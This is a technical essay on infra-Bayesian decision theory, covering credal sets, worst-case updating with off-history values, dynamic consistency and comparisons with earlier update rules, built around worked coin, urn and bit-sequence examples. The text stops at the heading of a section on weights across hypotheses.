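# Infra-Bayesian updating over all possible environments, and whether it can do without a prior

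## The question and the concepts it uses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in 2020. A reader of their introduction asked them what makes the agent prefer one environment when several fit everything it has seen so far. The reader could not see how the theory's update rule would favour a simple environment over others that fit equally well, unless it relied on a prior or some form of Occam's razor.

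The first posts date from August 2020, when Diffractor (the name under which Appel posts) and Vanessa set out the programme in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In a note they later added at the top, they say that the posts use obsolete notation and are hard to learn from. They recommend that newcomers start instead with Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, whose first three parts appeared between May and August 2025.

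### Ties under Bayes' rule

The reader's question arises in ordinary Bayesian learning too, and there the answer is short. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. When data D arrive, the agent multiplies each prior by the likelihood, meaning the probability of D under that hypothesis, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

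P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

Take three hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s, with priors 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Under the first two, the three digits that the agent goes on to see had probability 1. Under the third, every digit is a fair coin flip, so the same three digits had probability 1/8. The products are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.03125, and dividing by their total gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The coin-flip hypothesis has lost most of its weight. The other two have both gained, but the first is still exactly twice as probable as the second. The general rule for any pair is

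P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)]

When the two likelihoods are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of the priors is unchanged. Two hundred more digits that were certain under both hypotheses would leave it at 2 to 1. If a Bayesian favours the first hypothesis at that point, the preference comes from the prior, which usually gives simple hypotheses more weight.

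### Environments, histories and policies

A history is a finite record of actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any history, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action after any history. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a bird with three levers, which deliver seeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Here "lever 1, no seeds" is a history, and "always step on lever 3" is a policy, though a bad one because lever 3 is the least likely to deliver seeds.

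A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. If the bird begins by tossing a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The odds of getting seeds can also change over time. For example, a lever could deliver seeds half the time if it was the last one the bird visited, and always if it wasn't.

### Why a hypothesis became a set of environments

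Bayesian learning has a well-known guarantee of success that depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. For example, the setting is realizable if an agent considers every fixed bias a coin might have and the coin it watches has a fixed bias. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that an agent with a countable list of hypotheses converges on the truth with probability 1 if one of them is true.

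Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can happen when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. An agent that expects a coin of fixed but unknown bias, and thinks every bias equally likely, puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the flips alternate strictly between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2, the best approximation the agent's hypotheses allow. If they instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side.

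Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argue that realizability necessarily fails for an artificial general intelligence. Its environment is the entire world, which contains the agent itself and possibly other agents that are more complex. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler to compute than the agent is. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP in March 2021 that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She also pointed to a paradox of self-reference. If an agent may listen to a prediction of its own choice and do the opposite, nobody can give it a reliable prediction.

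A commenter under Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes learn a rule it cannot compute. Suppose a hidden rule labels networks of points, either with the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or with the size of the largest group that has no links at all. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose the network can submit one in which every point is linked to every other. The first rule labels that network with its number of points and the second labels it 1, so one label tells the learner which rule is in use. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and said it was extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. Nobody has proved this judgement about practice, but it is hard to think of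 a counterexample on the scale of the real world.

Kosoy and Appel addressed this problem by letting a hypothesis be a set of environments, understood as the claim that the true environment is in the set. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains every environment with that regularity, whatever the odd-numbered bits are, even if they are uncomputable. A set with one member is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, asked why a Bayesian could not simply average over the members of such a set. Kosoy answered that an average is itself a single distribution, so it gives definite predictions about the odd bits, and these can be only as complex as the agent can compute. An agent that uses the set makes no prediction about those bits.

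The truth still has to lie in one of the sets, so a realizability assumption remains. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call it "much weaker and more realistic" than the usual one.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

Within such a set, the agent has Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), uncertainty to which it assigns no probabilities. The standard example is an urn of red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A credal set represents this kind of uncertainty. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, it is an interval, such as all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the term "credal set" to Isaac Levi and the general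 theory to Peter Walley, both of whom worked on it long before infra-Bayesianism. Once the agent fixes a policy, each environment in a hypothesis yields one distribution over histories, so the whole hypothesis yields a set of them.

The agent has no probabilities over the members of the set, so it cannot maximise expected reward in the usual way. Instead, it follows the worst-case rule, also called maximin, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest.

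Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, has an example small enough to compute. A cheap test on eight blood samples cannot tell group A from group B. Five samples are A or B, one is AB and two are O. The credal set therefore contains every distribution with 1/8 on AB, 2/8 on O and the remaining 5/8 split in any way between A and B. Two treatments differ in effectiveness:

| | A | B | AB | O |
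|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Treatment 1 does worst if all five uncertain samples are A, with an expected effectiveness of 0.425. Treatment 2 does worst if all five are B, also with 0.425, so the two tie under the rule. A doctor who tosses a fair coin to choose between them does better, with an expected effectiveness of about 0.456. This figure is the same however the five samples split, because changing a sample from A to B raises treatment 1's effectiveness by as much as it lowers treatment 2's. An expensive test that separates the groups finds three A and two B. Treatment 2 then has the higher ordinary expected value, 0.4625 against 0.45.

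Gelb defends the pessimism of the rule with a betting game. Omega, a powerful predictor, will ask Bob one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 chance that the answer is yes. Bob may decline to bet. If he bets, he wins $1.10 when right and loses $1 when wrong. Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bets influence neither. Under any such distribution, either "yes to both" or "no to both" is right at least half the time, so he bets. Omega foresees his answers and, if he will get either question wrong, asks him that one. Bob therefore wins only when he is right on both, which happens one time in four, and his expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

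Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps all of Bob's possible distributions in one credal set. For any answers she could give, some distribution in the set gives her an expected loss, while declining gives 0 under every distribution, so she declines. If Omega picked its questions at random, however, she would be passing up an expected 5 cents a round.

A set of distributions was not enough for updating, so Kosoy and Appel had to add a record of the reward the agent expected from histories that an observation has since ruled out.

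### Regret and learnability

The worst-case rule selects a policy for one given hypothesis. An agent that does not know which hypothesis holds needs a policy that does well on each of them, and regret measures how far a policy falls short.

Let the reward rₜ at each step t lie between 0 and 1, and define the total reward as

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts, so letting γ tend to 1 amounts to lengthening the horizon. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps U between 0 and 1. The worst-case value of a policy π on a hypothesis h, and its regret, are then

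V(π, h) = the minimum, over environments μ in h, of the expected U when π meets μ

Reg(π, h) = the maximum of V(π′, h) over all policies π′, minus V(π, h)

*Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (Gelb, 2025) uses losses, so it takes the highest expected loss over the set. Setting reward equal to 1 minus loss turns its formulas into the ones used here. When h has one member, the formulas reduce to the classical definition.

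A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π(γ) for each γ, such that

Reg(π(γ), h) → 0 as γ → 1, for every h in the class

Some very small classes fail this test. One of Gelb's examples has just two environments. In the first, an agent that goes left on its first move stays in heaven forever, and one that goes right stays in hell forever. In the second, the directions are swapped. With reward 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell, an agent that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more for every γ, and no later action can reduce it. Learning theorists call such an irreversible loss a trap.

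Kosoy and Pathak use an undiscounted version. They define regret over T rounds as T times the best worst-case value per round, minus the expected total reward, and they want it to grow more slowly than T. Both versions set a modest standard, since they compare the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which environment within it is real. Suppose the bird knows only that lever 1 pays with a fixed probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and that lever 2 pays with a fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.95. Always choosing lever 1 guarantees 0.6, and no policy guarantees more, so its regret is zero, even if lever 2 really pays 95% of the time.

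### Two meanings of "no prior"

People who say that infra-Bayesianism works without a prior may mean that there are no probabilities inside a hypothesis. This is always true: the agent has no weights for the environments within a set, only the worst-case rule. Or they may mean that there are no weights across hypotheses, which holds for some results and fails for others. In the version Kosoy described on AXRP, the agent does have a prior, in the form of a weight w(h) for each set. It takes the minimum inside each set and then averages, so it chooses the policy with the highest

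Σ w(h) × V(π, h)

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can combine hypotheses in either way. Their "classical mixture" has weights that sum to 1. Their "Knightian mixture" is the plain union of the sets, with no weights. The choice of mixture can change which policy the agent prefers. Suppose one policy has worst-case values of 0.8 and 0.2 on two hypotheses, and a more cautious policy has 0.5 and 0.4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first policy wins by 0.74 to 0.49. Under the union, only each policy's lower value counts, so the cautious policy wins by 0.4 to 0.2.

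Kosoy and Pathak avoid weights in another way, by keeping the hypotheses separate and requiring low regret whichever one is true. This requirement is stricter than the one the union imposes, since a policy that only secures the worst case of the union may fall far short of what a more favourable hypothesis would guarantee.

Even with a prior, the exact weights may matter little in the long run. Gelb proves that for a countable, learnable class, any family of policies that is optimal for a non-dogmatic prior learns the whole class. A non-dogmatic prior gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight. If such a family's regret on a hypothesis of weight 0.001 stayed at 0.2, its average regret could never drop below 0.0002. But because the class is learnable, some other family has an average regret that tends to zero and would eventually beat it. The theorem doesn't show how fast the agent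 learns, though, and at any fixed γ two non-dogmatic priors can still lead the agent to different choices.

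## Two environments and one coin flip

Kosoy and Appel motivated their update rule with a game small enough to work out by hand. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails", and then the agent receives a reward. The hypothesis contains two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which pay as follows:

| | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
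|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the agent has four plans to choose from, leaving aside randomised ones. Each face has probability 1/2 in both environments, so the expected rewards are:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
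| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent plans to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

Now the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each environment on what the agent has seen. Both gave heads the same probability, so both stay in the set. "Heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for either choice, so the agent is indifferent, although its earlier plan favoured "tails".

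Conditioning has thrown away the half of the game in which the coin lands tails. An agent that says "tails" there expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from that half in COPY, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These are the off-history values of the two environments, the expected reward from histories that the observation has ruled out. Adding them to what the agent can still earn gives:

- "heads": 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25
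- "tails": 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5

The agent again prefers "tails" by the same margin as before the flip. The right answer when the coin lands heads depends on what the agent would have said if it had landed tails. If the agent had committed to saying "heads" in that case, the off-history values would be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now would then guarantee 0.25, while saying "tails" would guarantee nothing.

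Kosoy and Appel left out randomised policies, but the problem is even clearer with them. Suppose the agent always says "tails" on tails, and says "heads" with probability p on heads. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS. The best choice before the flip is p = 1/4, which guarantees 0.625. After heads, an agent that conditions each environment separately compares an expected reward of p in COPY with 1 − p in REVERSE HEADS. It chooses p = 1/2, which guarantees only 0.5 when evaluated before the flip.

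This agent lacks dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency requires that if two policies differ only after a certain history, and one looks better once the agent has reached that history and updated, then that policy also looked better from the start.

### The update rule step by step

To keep track of off-history values, Kosoy and Appel put weighted pairs (m, b) in the hypothesis instead of probability distributions. Here m is a measure, which works like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is an off-history value. Their name for such a pair is an a-measure, short for "affine measure". If f gives the reward for each outcome, the pair is worth m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. The worst-case value of the whole set is

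h(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in the set

An ordinary probability distribution is a pair in which m has total 1 and b is 0. A set of pairs is normalised if a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, that is, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Kosoy and Appel call a normalised set an infradistribution if it meets some technical conditions, such as being closed and convex. They also call the function h an infradistribution, because the set and h determine each other.

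Let Z be the set of outcomes that fit the observation, and let g give the reward for the outcomes that don't. The update has four steps:

1. In every pair, cut m down to the outcomes in Z, without rescaling it.
2. Add to b the expected reward that the pair had outside Z, which is the old m applied to g on those outcomes.
3. Subtract the smallest b in the set from every b.
4. Divide every m and every b by one common number, so that a constant reward of 1 is again worth 1.

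In the coin game, steps 1 and 2 leave both environments with a measure of 0.5 on heads. COPY has b = 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has b = 0.25. Step 3 lowers the b values to 0.25 and 0. A constant reward of 1 would now be worth 0.75 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the common divisor is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives COPY a measure of 1 on heads and b = 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS a measure of 1 on heads and b = 0. On the new scale, "tails" is worth 0.5 and "heads" is worth 0.

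The two environments now differ in b, so the updated hypothesis is no longer a plain set of probability distributions. Updating a credal set usually has this result, which is why the theory needs the pairs.

One formula combines the four steps:

(h | g, Z)(f) = [h(f on Z, g off Z) − h(0 on Z, g off Z)] / [h(1 on Z, g off Z) − h(0 on Z, g off Z)]

The expression "f on Z, g off Z" means the reward function that equals f on outcomes in Z and g on all others. Only the first term in the numerator depends on f. It is the worst-case value, calculated before the observation, of getting f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. The rest of the formula subtracts a constant and divides by a positive constant, which cannot change the order of two options. The rule is therefore dynamically consistent as long as g is what the agent would have received if the observation had not occurred. Aryal and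 colleagues meet this condition in their agent by using the same reward function for f and g.

With a single probability distribution μ, the worst-case value is just the ordinary expectation, and the formula becomes

[μ(f on Z) + μ(g off Z) − μ(g off Z)] / [μ(Z) + μ(g off Z) − μ(g off Z)] = μ(f on Z) / μ(Z)

This is the expected reward given Z by Bayes' rule. The off-history value g cancels, which is why a Bayesian can ignore it. For example, suppose a fair die has shown an even number and a six gives a reward of 1, while a two or a four gives 0. The expected reward is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, whatever the rewards for odd numbers. With several distributions in the set, different distributions can attain the minimum in different terms, and then g no longer cancels.

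Aryal and colleagues checked the Bayesian case by simulation. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single weighted pair, built from the same hypotheses and uniform prior as a classical Bayesian agent. Both agents then played four games, choosing repeatedly between two slot machines in each. With matching random seeds, their choices and regret were identical. Because steps 1 and 2 are linear, a mixture of two pairs updates to the same mixture of the updated pairs. The researchers used this to store only the corners of the set in their program.

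With g fixed, updating on two events one after the other, in either order, gives the same result as updating once on both together. For a noisy observation, Kosoy and Appel replace Z with a function L, where L(x) is the probability that outcome x would have produced the observation. The reward at x is then L(x)f(x) + (1 − L(x))g(x).

### When renormalisation fails

The denominator of the formula is the worst-case value of receiving 1 on Z minus the worst-case value of receiving 0 there, with g fixed elsewhere. For a single distribution, this difference is the probability of Z, so the update fails only when the agent sees something it gave probability 0. For a set of distributions, the update fails when no reward the agent could still receive would raise its worst-case value.

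This can happen even when some members of the set fit the observation well. Suppose A gave the observation probability 0.5 and B gave it probability 0. If g = 0, B has value 0 whatever happens on Z. The worst case is therefore always 0, so the denominator is 0 and the rule gives no answer. The hypothesis that contains every environment fails the same way when g = 0, because for any uncertain observation it has a member like B.

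With g = 1, the same observation causes no trouble. B is now worth 1, the highest possible value, whatever the agent does. B's value is therefore never below A's, and the updated value is the expected reward under A. An agent with weights across several hypotheses has another safeguard, because a hypothesis drops out of the weighted sum if the agent's actions can't change its value.

### How evidence counts inside a set

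COPY and REVERSE HEADS both gave heads probability 0.5. Suppose instead that environment A gives the observation probability 0.5 and environment B gives it 0.01. Let f_A and f_B be the expected rewards after the observation under A and B. A Bayesian with equal priors would consider A fifty times as probable as B after the observation. An infra-Bayesian has no probabilities to shift between them, so the evidence can matter only through the two measures and the off-history values.

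If g = 0, there is no off-history value to add. Step 1 leaves A worth 0.5 f_A and B worth 0.01 f_B. A constant reward of 1 would be worth the smaller of 0.5 and 0.01, so everything has to be divided by 0.01:

updated value = min(0.5 f_A, 0.01 f_B) / 0.01 = min(50 f_A, f_B)

The poorly fitting B now determines the value of almost every option. A matters only if f_A is less than a fiftieth of f_B.

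If g = 1, A has an off-history value of 0.5 and B has one of 0.99. The smaller of these is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves A with 0 and B with 0.49. The common divisor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5:

updated value = min(0.5 f_A, 0.01 f_B + 0.49) / 0.5 = min(f_A, 0.98 + 0.02 f_B)

Now A determines the value of every option for which f_A is at most 0.98. Suppose one action has expected rewards of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and another has 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. With g = 0, the actions are worth 0.1 and 0.8, so the agent chooses the second, which does better under B. With g = 1, they are worth 0.9 and 0.2, so it chooses the first, which does better under A.

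The reason is that B assigned 99% probability to the other outcome. If the agent would have received nothing in that case, its only chance of a reward in B lies in the 1% case that occurred, so an agent that wants to protect its worst case concentrates on B. If it would have received the full reward, B guarantees at least 0.99 overall, and the agent doesn't need to guard against it. When g is a constant c between 0 and 1, A sets the value whenever f_A is below 0.98c + 0.02 f_B. In the example with two actions, the agent's choice switches when c is about 0.2.

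*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal essay by an outside reader, illustrates the rule with a search for a phone in a dark room. Its simulation starts from two bell-shaped distributions over the phone's position. With g = 1, the essay reports that the distribution which had predicted the evidence badly grew strongly, and concludes that the searcher would drop everything learned so far at the slightest sign of trouble. The formula supports a different reading, because the badly fitting member's off-history value grows while its measure shrinks, from 1 to 0.02 in the example of A and B. Under the worst-case rule, a high off-history value makes a member less likely to determine the choice.

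The update rule can thus favour one environment over another even when there is no prior over the set. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the rewards the agent would have received if it had seen something else, so A does not count for more just because it fits the observation better.

### Whether the present self should obey the past self

One commenter on the 2020 posts doubted that dynamic consistency was worth having, because the plan made before the flip may no longer seem relevant once the coin has landed heads. To illustrate this, the commenter changed one reward, so that saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 instead of 0. Before the flip, always saying "tails" is still the best of the four plans. It guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees 0.3. The commenter asked why the agent shouldn't say "heads" after the coin lands heads, since that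 guarantees at least 0.1 from then on and saying "tails" may give nothing.

Kosoy replied that one could ask the same of a Bayesian. Priors are subjective, so it isn't obvious why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule, and some people deny that they should. She still thought it was worth asking how an earlier self would want its successors to act if it could bind them. For learning algorithms, she gave a more practical reason. Regret bounds measure performance from the starting point, so an algorithm built to satisfy them should stay consistent with that point. She made an exception for cases where the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self has seen the results of more computations.

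Her practical reason is good for someone who designs an agent and will judge it on its whole run. It is weaker for an agent that only cares about what it can still affect, as another commenter's version of the game shows. You walk into a room and learn that you are either in world A, where answering "heads" pays 1 and "tails" pays 0, or in world B, where the payments are reversed. You have no probabilities for the two worlds, so you pick "heads" arbitrarily. A voice then tells you that a fair coin has come up heads. If it had come up tails, "tails" would have paid 1 and "heads" 0 in world A, and either answer would have paid 0.5 in world B.

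This is the game of COPY and REVERSE HEADS with the rules announced late. An agent that wants to act as it would have planned must now switch to "tails", although the payments for its two options have not changed. A reply compared the case to counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor asks you for $10 after a coin lands tails and says it would have given you $100 on heads if it had predicted you would pay. Paying has an expected value of $45 before the flip but costs $10 after the coin lands tails. People who would pay would probably accept the switch to "tails" too.

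In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) model the worst case as a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set, and they distinguish two games by when the bookie picks. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the best plan made in advance is optimal, and conditioning each distribution separately may lead the agent away from it. If the bookie can wait until after the observation, conditioning each distribution separately is correct.

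The coin game confirms this. A bookie who waits can use COPY after heads and REVERSE HEADS after tails. Always saying "tails" then guarantees only 0.25, the same as matching the coin, so the indifference after heads is justified. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, though, is the claim that one environment in the set is true throughout, which corresponds to a bookie who picks first. An agent that fears a bookie who waits can add the missing combinations to its hypothesis: COPY after heads with REVERSE HEADS after tails, and REVERSE HEADS after heads with COPY after tails. A set that contains all such combinations is called rectangular. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular and every observation has positive probability under every distribution, planning ahead and conditioning later lead to the same choices for any rewards.

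Ignoring the earlier plan can also cost the agent money under every distribution it considers possible. Peter Walley's example of two coin tosses, which Grünwald and Halpern discuss, shows this. Each toss is fair on its own, but the second may depend on the first in any way. Before either toss, a ticket that pays 1 if the second lands heads is worth exactly 0.5. After the first toss, the probability of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that conditions each distribution separately now values the ticket at 0, its worst case, and will sell it for 0.4. It does this whichever way the first toss lands, so it always ends up with 0.4 instead of a ticket that was worth 0.5.

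An agent that adds off-history values keeps the ticket. Suppose it planned to keep the ticket whether the first toss landed heads or tails, and the toss lands heads. Keeping the ticket is still worth 0.5 under every distribution. Selling it would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the tails half of the plan might add nothing, so the worst case would be 0.2.

Another commenter suggested that full consistency might take a limited agent more effort than it saves, since people manage without it. The reply was that there is no reason to require less when the theory already provides full consistency, though a practical algorithm might well use a simpler rule.

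### Earlier update rules for sets of probabilities

Economists and statisticians had studied updates for sets of probabilities long before 2020, and two rules dominated. Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution in the set. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) derived this rule from axioms about preferences. She defended it as the cautious choice because a cautious agent drops a distribution only when sure that it is false. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions those. In the example of A and B, full updating gives min(f_A, f_B), however badly B fits the observation, and maximum-likelihood updating gives f_A alone. Heyen constructed a two-urn example in which the maximum-likelihood rule behaves unintuitively.

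*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a family of rules between these two, in which the agent conditions every distribution that remains plausible enough. It argues that an agent that uses evidence to tell its distributions apart in this way must sometimes reverse its earlier plans. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids such reversals because it never removes a distribution from the set for being implausible, although B may lose its influence over the choice.

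Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, tested the older rules on a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set gives black probability 1/3, red anything from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow the rest. After the draw, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if it is right. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays 0, and in the other it pays 1. Applying each rule gives these worst-case values for the two bets:

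| | Yellow pays 0: black | Yellow pays 0: red | Yellow pays 1: black | Yellow pays 1: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the draw | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| Full Bayesian, after "not yellow" | 4/9 | 3/7 | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| Maximum likelihood, after "not yellow" | 4/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Infra-Bayesian, after "not yellow" | 4/7 | 3/7 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing and on red if yellow pays 1. With full Bayesian updating it chooses black in both versions, and with maximum-likelihood updating it chooses red in both, so under either rule it abandons one of its plans. With the infra-Bayesian rule it follows both plans, because g is 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

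Hanany and Klibanoff found different rules that respect such plans 13 years before infra-Bayesianism. Their agent conditions only part of the credal set, and which part depends on the decision it faces. When yellow pays nothing, it can keep the distributions that, after updating, give black a probability from 1/2 to 4/7. When yellow pays 1, it can keep those from 4/9 to 1/2. A probability of exactly 1/2 would work for both versions, so Hanany and Klibanoff added a third option to remove this overlap, which pays 19/36 on any ball that isn't yellow. The ranges then become 19/36 to 4/7 and 4/9 to 17/36. No single updated set can support both plans, so a consistent agent has to use something besides its old beliefs and the observation. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the off-history value.

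In 2020, Kosoy and Appel acknowledged earlier work on sets of distributions, but they listed the extra number b, and the dynamically consistent update it makes possible, among the main innovations they had not found elsewhere. Kosoy later corrected this in a comment, writing that the "correct update rule actually does appear in the literature". She meant Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993).

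Pires explains that, under their rule, the agent compares two options after an event by giving both the same fixed payoff outside the event and then applying the preferences it had at the start. That fixed payoff is g, and the rule ranks the options in the same order as the infra-Bayesian formula. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured the best possible prize as the fixed payoff, or g = 1. They showed that this choice coincides with maximum-likelihood updating for agents that can be described both by a set of distributions and by a single non-additive probability (one for which the probabilities of separate events need not add up). The urn is such a case, and the maximum-likelihood values in the table are the infra-Bayesian values for g = 1. For A and B the match is close but not exact, since min(f_A, 0.98 + 0.02 f_B) differs from f_A when f_A is very high.

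Kosoy's correction is therefore right about the formula, but fixing the payoff at the best prize does not give dynamic consistency in general, since it leads to the wrong bet when yellow pays nothing. Wang (2003) cites a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler as a reason to fix the payoff at the best or worst possible. They had shown that preferences based on non-additive probabilities remain of the same kind after updating only if the payoff is fixed at one of these extremes. Weighted pairs remove this restriction, because updating a set of them with any g gives another set of weighted pairs, as long as renormalisation doesn't fail.

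Kosoy now says the main novelty is combining sets of probabilities with the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by acting and receiving rewards). She still sees some advantages in the 2020 formulation of the update. But when another commenter suggested that the theory's guarantees had depended on finding a good update rule, she doubted it and said good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice.

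## Three environments that agree for 200 steps

The reader who asked how the update rule deals with ties gave an example with three environments. Each produces one bit per step and fits the same 200-bit record, which alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1.

- E1 gives 1 at every odd step and 0 at every even step, for ever.
- E2 does the same up to step 200. From step 201 on, its bits come from a random process that no program can compute.
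- E3 responds to the agent's actions, and the actions that the agent happened to take produced the same 200 bits.

The reader thought that an agent with this record should favour E1.

Suppose the agent presses a left or right button before each bit appears. In E3, left gives 0 and right gives 1, and so far the agent has pressed right at every odd step and left at every even step. In E1 and E2, the buttons have no effect.

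### Why the update changes nothing

Put all three environments in one set, with no probabilities among them. Assume also that the agent's plan contains no random choices, so it was certain to press the buttons it did. Each environment then gave the 200 bits probability 1, and the four steps of the update go as follows:

1. Every environment keeps a measure of 1, because none of them gave any probability to a different record.
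2. Every off-history value stays at 0, because the agent had no chance of collecting a reward from a different record.
3. The smallest off-history value is 0, so there is nothing to subtract.
4. A constant reward of 1 is still worth 1, so the common divisor is 1.

The update leaves the reader's three environments unchanged. Equal probabilities alone don't guarantee this. COPY and REVERSE HEADS also gave the observation the same probability, but they differed in their off-history values, which came from the other half of the game. There is no other half here, so the choice of g also has no effect, although it could reverse the agent's decision in the example of A and B.

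### A bet on the next bit

Now let the agent bet on bit 201. It receives 1 if it predicts the bit correctly and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the numbers simple, let E2's unknown process be a fair coin, and leave E3 aside until the agent's actions matter. A fourth environment, SWITCH, alternates like E1 for 200 steps and then gives the opposite of E1's bit at every step. The expected rewards are:

| | Predict 1 | Predict 0 |
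|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 0 |
| E2 as a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SWITCH | 0 | 1 |

If the set contains only E1 and E2, predicting 1 has a worst case of 0.5 and predicting 0 has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore predicts E1's bit, as the reader wanted. Both predictions are worth the same in E2, so the choice depends entirely on the other member of the set, and E1's simplicity and fit to the record don't affect it. If the set contained SWITCH and E2 instead, the agent would predict 0 by the same margin.

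The coin does not have to be fair. If E2 gives a 1 at step 201 with probability 0.01, predicting 1 guarantees 0.01 and predicting 0 still guarantees nothing, so an agent that has to pick one predicts 1. If it could randomize, choosing 0 or 1 with equal chances would guarantee 0.5.

With E1, E2 and SWITCH all in the set, both predictions have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A random choice again guarantees 0.5, but the agent could have guaranteed that at step 1, so the 200 bits have not helped it. Any larger set that includes E1 and SWITCH, such as the set of every possible continuation, leads to the same tie. The reader was therefore right that, with a single set, the update gives the agent no reason to favour E1 over other environments that predicted the same record.

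### Weights across hypotheses

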